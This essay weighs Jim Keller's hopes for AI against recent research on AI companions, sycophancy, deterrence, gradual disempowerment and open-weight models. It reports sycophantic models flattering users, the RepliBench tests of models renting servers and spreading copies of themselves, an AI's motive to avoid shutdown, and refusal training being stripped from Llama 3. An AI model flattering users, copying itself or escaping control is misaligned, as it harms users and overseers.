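Keller foresees a trillion humans and a trillion AIs, probably spread over several planets. He thinks more people with more independence produce more variety. This is reasonable for humans, but a trillion AIs could be copies of a few models. Kokotajlo describes a future in which one to five companies each run a million copies of up to three top models, so about ten minds decide almost everything.

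A trillion humans is also far more than demographers expect. In 2024 the United Nations projected that the world population would peak at about 10.3 billion in the 2080s. If all trillion lived on Earth, there would be about 6,700 people per square kilometre of land, counting deserts and Antarctica. That is denser than London, so the land would no longer look mostly empty from an airplane.

Pageau objected that abundance already brings a kind of nihilism, which can get worse when people get more of what they desire. Keller agreed that a life spent piling up gold would be boring. He said a good life is having some quality friends, doing what you want and having some insight.

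### AI friends

In November 2022 Keller predicted that "in five or 10 years, most people's best friends will be AIs". He said these AIs would know people really well and be interested in them.

The early end of that range looks very unlikely. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) reports a survey of 2,028 adults representative of the UK population. A third had used AI for companionship, social interaction or emotional support in the past year, but only 8% did so weekly and 4% daily. Even the weekly users may not consider the AI a friend, let alone their best friend. But use was concentrated among younger people, so the later date is harder to rule out.

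Pageau worried that an AI friend would be like a genie, granting a wish for perfect kindness when nobody had understood the implications. Keller replied that a young person given unlimited drink for six months will fall down drunk and then get over it. He said a friend who is always your friend is "probably going to get boring", and he preferred an AI friend that was interesting and shared your interests. Peterson agreed, saying that marriages are at risk when spouses are too positive to each other as well as when they are too negative.

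Researchers call an AI's excessive agreement or flattery sycophancy. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) reported two experiments on its effects with 1,604 people. In March 2026, Cheng and colleagues published a version in *Science* with a third experiment, bringing the total to 2,405 people. They also tested 11 leading models, which endorsed users' actions 49% more often than humans did.

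In two of the experiments, people imagined themselves in a dispute where Reddit users had judged them to be in the wrong, then read a reply that either took their side or didn't. In the other, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a flattering or an unflattering AI over eight turns of live chat. Those who talked to the flattering AI rated themselves about 25% more in the right and were about 10% less willing to repair the relationship. They also rated its answers about 9% higher in quality and said they were 13% more likely to come back.

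So people like flattery at first, and it can make them worse friends to other people. But each person took part only once, so these experiments can't show whether flattery gets boring. They also had no neutral condition, so part of the difference may come from the unflattering AI's criticism.

In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) followed a representative US sample for three weeks. People who talked to a sycophantic AI became nearly as likely to ask it for personal advice as to ask close friends and family, and they became less satisfied with their real-world social interactions. When participants could choose among several styles of AI, most preferred the sycophantic one because it made them feel most understood, not because its advice was better.

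Kirk and colleagues ran a four-week trial that gives Keller more support, though they varied how warmly the AI sought a relationship, not how much it agreed with people. They adjusted a language model's internal activity to make five versions, from cold and formal to very warm, and had each person talk to one of them every weekday. At the first session, people rated the warmer versions 11 points more engaging than the colder ones on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth, the gap was 4 points. A moderately warm AI was the most appealing and the warmest version put people off, which fits Peterson's remark about marriage.

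But people can want something more while liking it less. Participants' sadness at ending the conversations grew over the month, and it grew faster with the warmer versions. Kirk and colleagues sorted people by changes in how much they liked the AI and how attached they were to it. Only 18% declined in both, as Keller would predict of someone who got bored and moved on. Another 23% liked the AI less but had grown more attached to it, and 45% increased in both. The warmer versions did not measurably improve emotional or social health. Four weeks is much shorter than the six months Keller gave his young drinker, so more of these people might lose interest eventually, but most had grown more attached by the end of the study.

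## Which dangers does he accept, and who would keep them in check?

On The Jordan B. Peterson Podcast in 2022, Keller said he worries a lot more about "people burning down the world" than about AI. He said that he likes people and believes in them but thinks they have all kinds of nefarious goals, and that his nephew calls him a "cynical optimist". He also said that people who gain power with no checks on them typically run amok.

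Keller called AI a bigger change than the internet and said people should be worrying about whether it becomes "a winner-take-all thing". He also thought engineers who feel they are only tuning an algorithm to get more clicks might make something "beastly".

### AI that copies itself

In what he called a nightmare question, Pageau asked whether an AI could become completely autonomous, building itself in automated factories and choosing its own goals. Keller answered with his prediction about his friend's cheap computer, whose model could buy more machines and copy itself. He didn't present this as a threat, and said only that humans and AI models would at some point have to work out their own form of self-regulation. But even without an instinct to survive, a model could copy itself because more copies would help with its task or because somebody told it to.

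Sid Black, Asa Cooper Stickland and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute tested how close models were to doing this in *RepliBench* (2025). They divided it into obtaining money and computers, copying out the model's weights, installing the copy elsewhere, and keeping it running. They wrote 86 tasks in 20 groups. In 15 of the groups, the best model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had a better than even chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts. The models could rent cloud servers and write programs that spread themselves, but struggled to pass identity checks and to keep copies running for long.

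The team concluded that these models posed no credible threat of self-replication. But those models were from early 2025, and today's often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. The technical part of Keller's prediction will probably come true well before 2032.

### Weapons

Pageau thought somebody would inevitably weaponise AI. Keller replied that weapons don't need very smart AI to become much more effective. He said you can already make a gun that hits everybody in a room without anyone aiming it. The war in Ukraine supports his point, since both sides have flown cheap drones whose software is far below human intelligence but can stay on a target after jamming cuts off the pilot.

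He also wasn't sure that adding intelligence would be the tipping point, because armies can already do far more damage than the planet could take. But an AI that could reliably find submarines would undermine nuclear deterrence without adding a single warhead, because deterrence depends on each side being able to strike back after an attack. Daniel Kokotajlo told Rodriguez that the United States and China each have reason to fear that if they hold back, the other might use AI to build weapons that win wars and possibly even dismantle nuclear deterrence.

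### Self-regulation

Keller uses "self-regulation" to mean the way people, groups and societies check one another and correct course after a disruptive change. His main example is the atomic bomb. He said the world has lived with it since the 1940s mostly because the response to an attack would be far worse than anything the attacker could gain. Still, he hoped we would get through AI more successfully than we did the Cold War.

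Deterrence is worth improving on because it offers little protection against false alarms. A government that believes it is already under attack may fire back. In September 1983 a Soviet early-warning system reported five incoming American missiles, and the officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, correctly decided that it was a false alarm.

Keller's second example is the American suburb. After the Second World War, developers built huge numbers of houses with yards near good schools. He grew up in what he called a "suburban dystopia", where people were cut off from one another. Planners later built towns around a hub with places to go and eat. He admitted that the fix was incomplete, since some suburbs are still dystopian and some people learned to live with them.

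Online platforms have been repaired even less. Keller pointed out that nobody fights with a hammer for its attention, whereas platforms funded by advertising compete for ours. He thought society could decide to end that business model, and noted that alcohol has been illegal at various times. Prohibition is an awkward precedent, because the United States gave it up after 13 years. Society has that power but has hardly used it on online platforms, and in early 2026 OpenAI began testing advertisements in ChatGPT.

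Keller said on the Lex Fridman Podcast in 2020 that the malignant side of competition "seems to be self limiting", though occasionally "super horrible". But self-regulation works by trial and error. Planners could learn from a bad suburb while people lived in it for decades, but nobody would be left to learn from a mistake that killed everyone.

### Would there be time?

When Keller asked why people had been smart enough to fix some of the suburbs' problems, Peterson answered that they had 20 years to do it. Peterson doubted that regulation could keep up with equally large changes that came much faster. Keller himself had already said that the next 20 years of progress would probably take five to ten. At that rate, society would have to correct its mistakes two to four times as quickly.

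He replied that 10,000 angry people online could then frighten a company into firing somebody, but he expected companies to learn within five years that 10,000 people aren't many. He added that children quickly find new things natural. That may be true of social media, but a danger can remain even after people get used to it.

The ozone layer would have been a better example for him. Scientists reported a hole over Antarctica in 1985, and in 1987 governments signed the Montreal Protocol to limit the chemicals responsible. So societies can act quickly, at least when they can measure the damage and a few manufacturers can switch to substitutes. AI companies have no comparable substitute for their most capable models, and experts still disagree about how dangerous those models are.

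### Deterring something unlike us

Keller is more convincing than Pageau on whether the Cold War stayed cold because each side saw the other as human. Deterrence requires an opponent that has something to lose and believes the threat, but the two sides don't have to be alike. If Bostrom is right that an AI with almost any goal has a reason to avoid being switched off, people could deter it by threatening to switch it off.

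It is harder to say how long people could make that threat. In the future Kokotajlo described to Rodriguez, superintelligent AI at first needs the human economy. Its owners buy car factories and convert them to make robots. They also hire millions of people, and the AI coaches them through construction work over their phones. During that period, workers could refuse to work and engineers could cut the power.

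Robots would eventually take over those jobs. Kokotajlo thinks a fully automated economy could in principle double in size every few weeks or even every few hours, because grass and algae grow that fast. The comparison is weak, since grass doesn't need manufactured parts such as ball bearings or computer chips. Even if the change took decades, people would lose this form of deterrence once machines could run the power stations and factories on their own.

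### What if institutions stop needing people?

*Gradual Disempowerment* (January 2025), by Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues, poses a deeper problem for Keller. They argue that economies, governments and cultures serve people partly because they need people to function. People vote and choose what to buy, but they also work, pay taxes and serve in the army, and they can refuse to.

If AI becomes able to do nearly all of this better and more cheaply, a company that keeps its human staff will lose business to one that doesn't, and a country that holds back its AI industry may fall behind its rivals. Each therefore has a reason to replace people, even if nobody wants the overall result.

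People then lose much of their leverage. A government funded by taxes from AI companies has less reason to keep its citizens educated and content, just as governments funded by oil revenue are often less accountable to theirs. If its police are machines, it also has less to fear from protests.

Normally people can use one institution to correct another, for instance by voting for a government that will restrain companies. Kulveit and colleagues expect this to fail if people lose influence over all their institutions at once. Wealthy AI companies could shape the laws, and AI-made media could shape what voters want. People could permanently lose control of their future this way, even if no AI seized power.

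This objection is serious because Keller's remedy relies on the same pressures that would weaken. Advertisers fear boycotts and politicians fear voters only as long as people have money or power that somebody needs.

Keller could point to pensioners, whose rights have outlasted their economic usefulness. They do little paid work, yet politicians in most democracies court them because they vote and own property. But pensioners live among workers, soldiers and officials who expect to grow old themselves. If nobody's work mattered, there would be no such group to defend everyone else. The argument also assumes that AI will replace nearly all human work. If some essential jobs remained, the people who did them would keep some leverage.

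### Could anyone stop it?

Keller described AI as a huge wave and said "you can't stop a wave with your hand". His reason was that so many startups and researchers were working on it in public. In 2020, he had told Fridman something similar about his own career, that if he weren't there, somebody else would do it. Peterson, who was the one to call AI "unstoppable", said he had once asked Keller why people don't just stop. He recalled Keller answering, in part, that the outcome might be good or bad and that it wasn't obvious anyone could stop it.

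Keller is probably right that one engineer's resignation would change very little, but governments have far more power, and the most advanced AI depends on vast numbers of chips that only a few factories can make. Kokotajlo wants the United States and China to agree on limits and to check them by tracking those chips. He thinks it would be relatively easy to learn where the chips are and whether they are switched on. It would take more research to tell whether a chip is training a new model or only running an existing one, and more still to do so without exposing state secrets.

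Such an agreement would be more likely to slow AI than to stop it. Better algorithms keep reducing the number of chips developers need, and nobody can withdraw methods that are already published. But slowing it would still be valuable on Keller's own view, because self-regulation takes time.

### Cheap AI for everyone

Keller's remedy for a winner-take-all outcome is for everybody to have AI. Early computers belonged to corporations, he said, and then the personal computer put everyone online. Somebody could get a government document, post it, and have 100,000 people read it. He expected the cost of AI to fall so fast that people would soon have their own AI app to remove ads, compare 15 versions of a news story and point out the manipulation in each.

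Keller knew that openness doesn't always last. He said that Microsoft had let anybody write and sell a cheap program and later became "a difficult company", and that Apple created the App Store but takes 30% of the proceeds. When Pageau argued that each increase in power produces both more decentralisation and more control, Keller agreed that the waves were getting bigger.

He has since built a business on the same hope. When Morgan asked him in *Unleashing An Open Source Torrent On CPUs And AI Engines* why anyone needed another AI chip, he replied that "the world abhors monopoly". He told Anadolu Agency (2025) that companies don't need $100 billion to develop an AI processor, despite what people would like you to believe. Tenstorrent would profit from a less concentrated market.

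Even his company, Tenstorrent, no longer assumes that computing will follow the pattern of the personal computer. *An open future* (2025), a Tenstorrent essay, warns at the start that AI is changing the laws that once governed computing. It also describes Bell's law, the observation that a new class of computers arrives about every ten years and gives more people access. A fully loaded IBM PC cost $4,500 in 1981, while an iPhone many millions of times faster costs $1,129.

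One reason is the cost of training. A cheaper processor helps, but Konwinski (2026) points out in *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution* that training a new leading model costs billions of dollars in total. He adds that the best models, the largest computing clusters and many of the best researchers are increasingly inside a few closed laboratories. Kokotajlo also expects this concentration, because huge data centres and training runs bring huge returns. He thinks AI could instead develop gradually across millions of small clusters, but only if governments coordinate early to make that happen.

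Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are the closest thing to Keller's personal computer. In late 2026 the best ones are Chinese and some months behind the leading closed models. *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen* (The Record, November 2026) describes a report by the Republican chairs of two congressional committees, who found that American companies, including Airbnb and DoorDash, were adopting the Chinese models because they are cheap, work well and are easy to customise. The chairs consider this a security risk and want the United States to build up its own open models.

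So Keller was right that capable AI would spread widely. Whether it can also keep the leading companies in check depends on how much a few months matter. If some measure of capability doubles every *T* months, a model that is *L* months behind falls short by a factor of

2^(*L*/*T*).

The length of the coding tasks that AI can complete, a measure Kokotajlo cites, was doubling about every six months in 2025. On that trend, a model six months behind can handle tasks half as long. If automating AI research made progress ten times faster and the lag stayed at six months, the leading model could handle tasks about 1,000 times as long (2¹⁰). Open developers would speed up too if they had similar AI systems doing their research, but the leaders might keep their best systems to themselves.

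People also need hardware to run what they download. DeepSeek's R1, an open-weight model from January 2025, has 671 billion parameters. At one byte each, they would fill the memory of 28 RTX 4090 gaming cards. Cheaper hardware will help, as Keller expects, but a large company will still be able to run far more copies than a household.

### The risk of spreading misuse

If everybody has powerful AI, so do the people Keller worries about most. Developers train models to refuse dangerous requests, but anyone who has the weights can undo that training. In *Badllama 3* (2024), Dmitrii Volkov reported removing it from the larger version of Meta's Llama 3 in 30 minutes on a single GPU. A company can block a customer who misuses a model on its servers, but it can't take back a model that people have already downloaded. Open weights also make it easier for a model to copy itself, since nobody has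 to steal the weights first.

Developers can reduce this risk by leaving dangerous knowledge out of a model. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), Kyle O'Brien, Stephen Casper and colleagues filtered texts related to biological threats out of the training data. Their models then withstood up to 10,000 steps of retraining on such texts, though they could still use dangerous information if someone supplied it in the prompt.

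Keller's best defence of wide distribution is about information. He said it is very hard to fake a story when a billion people can compare notes, and that nobody can erase a fact stored on thousands of hard drives. This is a good argument against censorship and propaganda, but it doesn't apply to biological weapons, where one group could cause a catastrophe even if everybody else used AI responsibly.

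Kokotajlo would accept a world with only a few leading AIs and let everyone vote on the values those AIs must have, including a share of the profits for all. He thinks this is more realistic than spreading AI across a billion separate computers. Having only a few AIs would make misuse easier to control, but his approach requires developers to solve alignment and governments to force companies to give up power. Binding rules of any kind are still some way off in the United States. In early December 2026, Congress had three major proposals to regulate the most advanced AI, but none had become law, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026).
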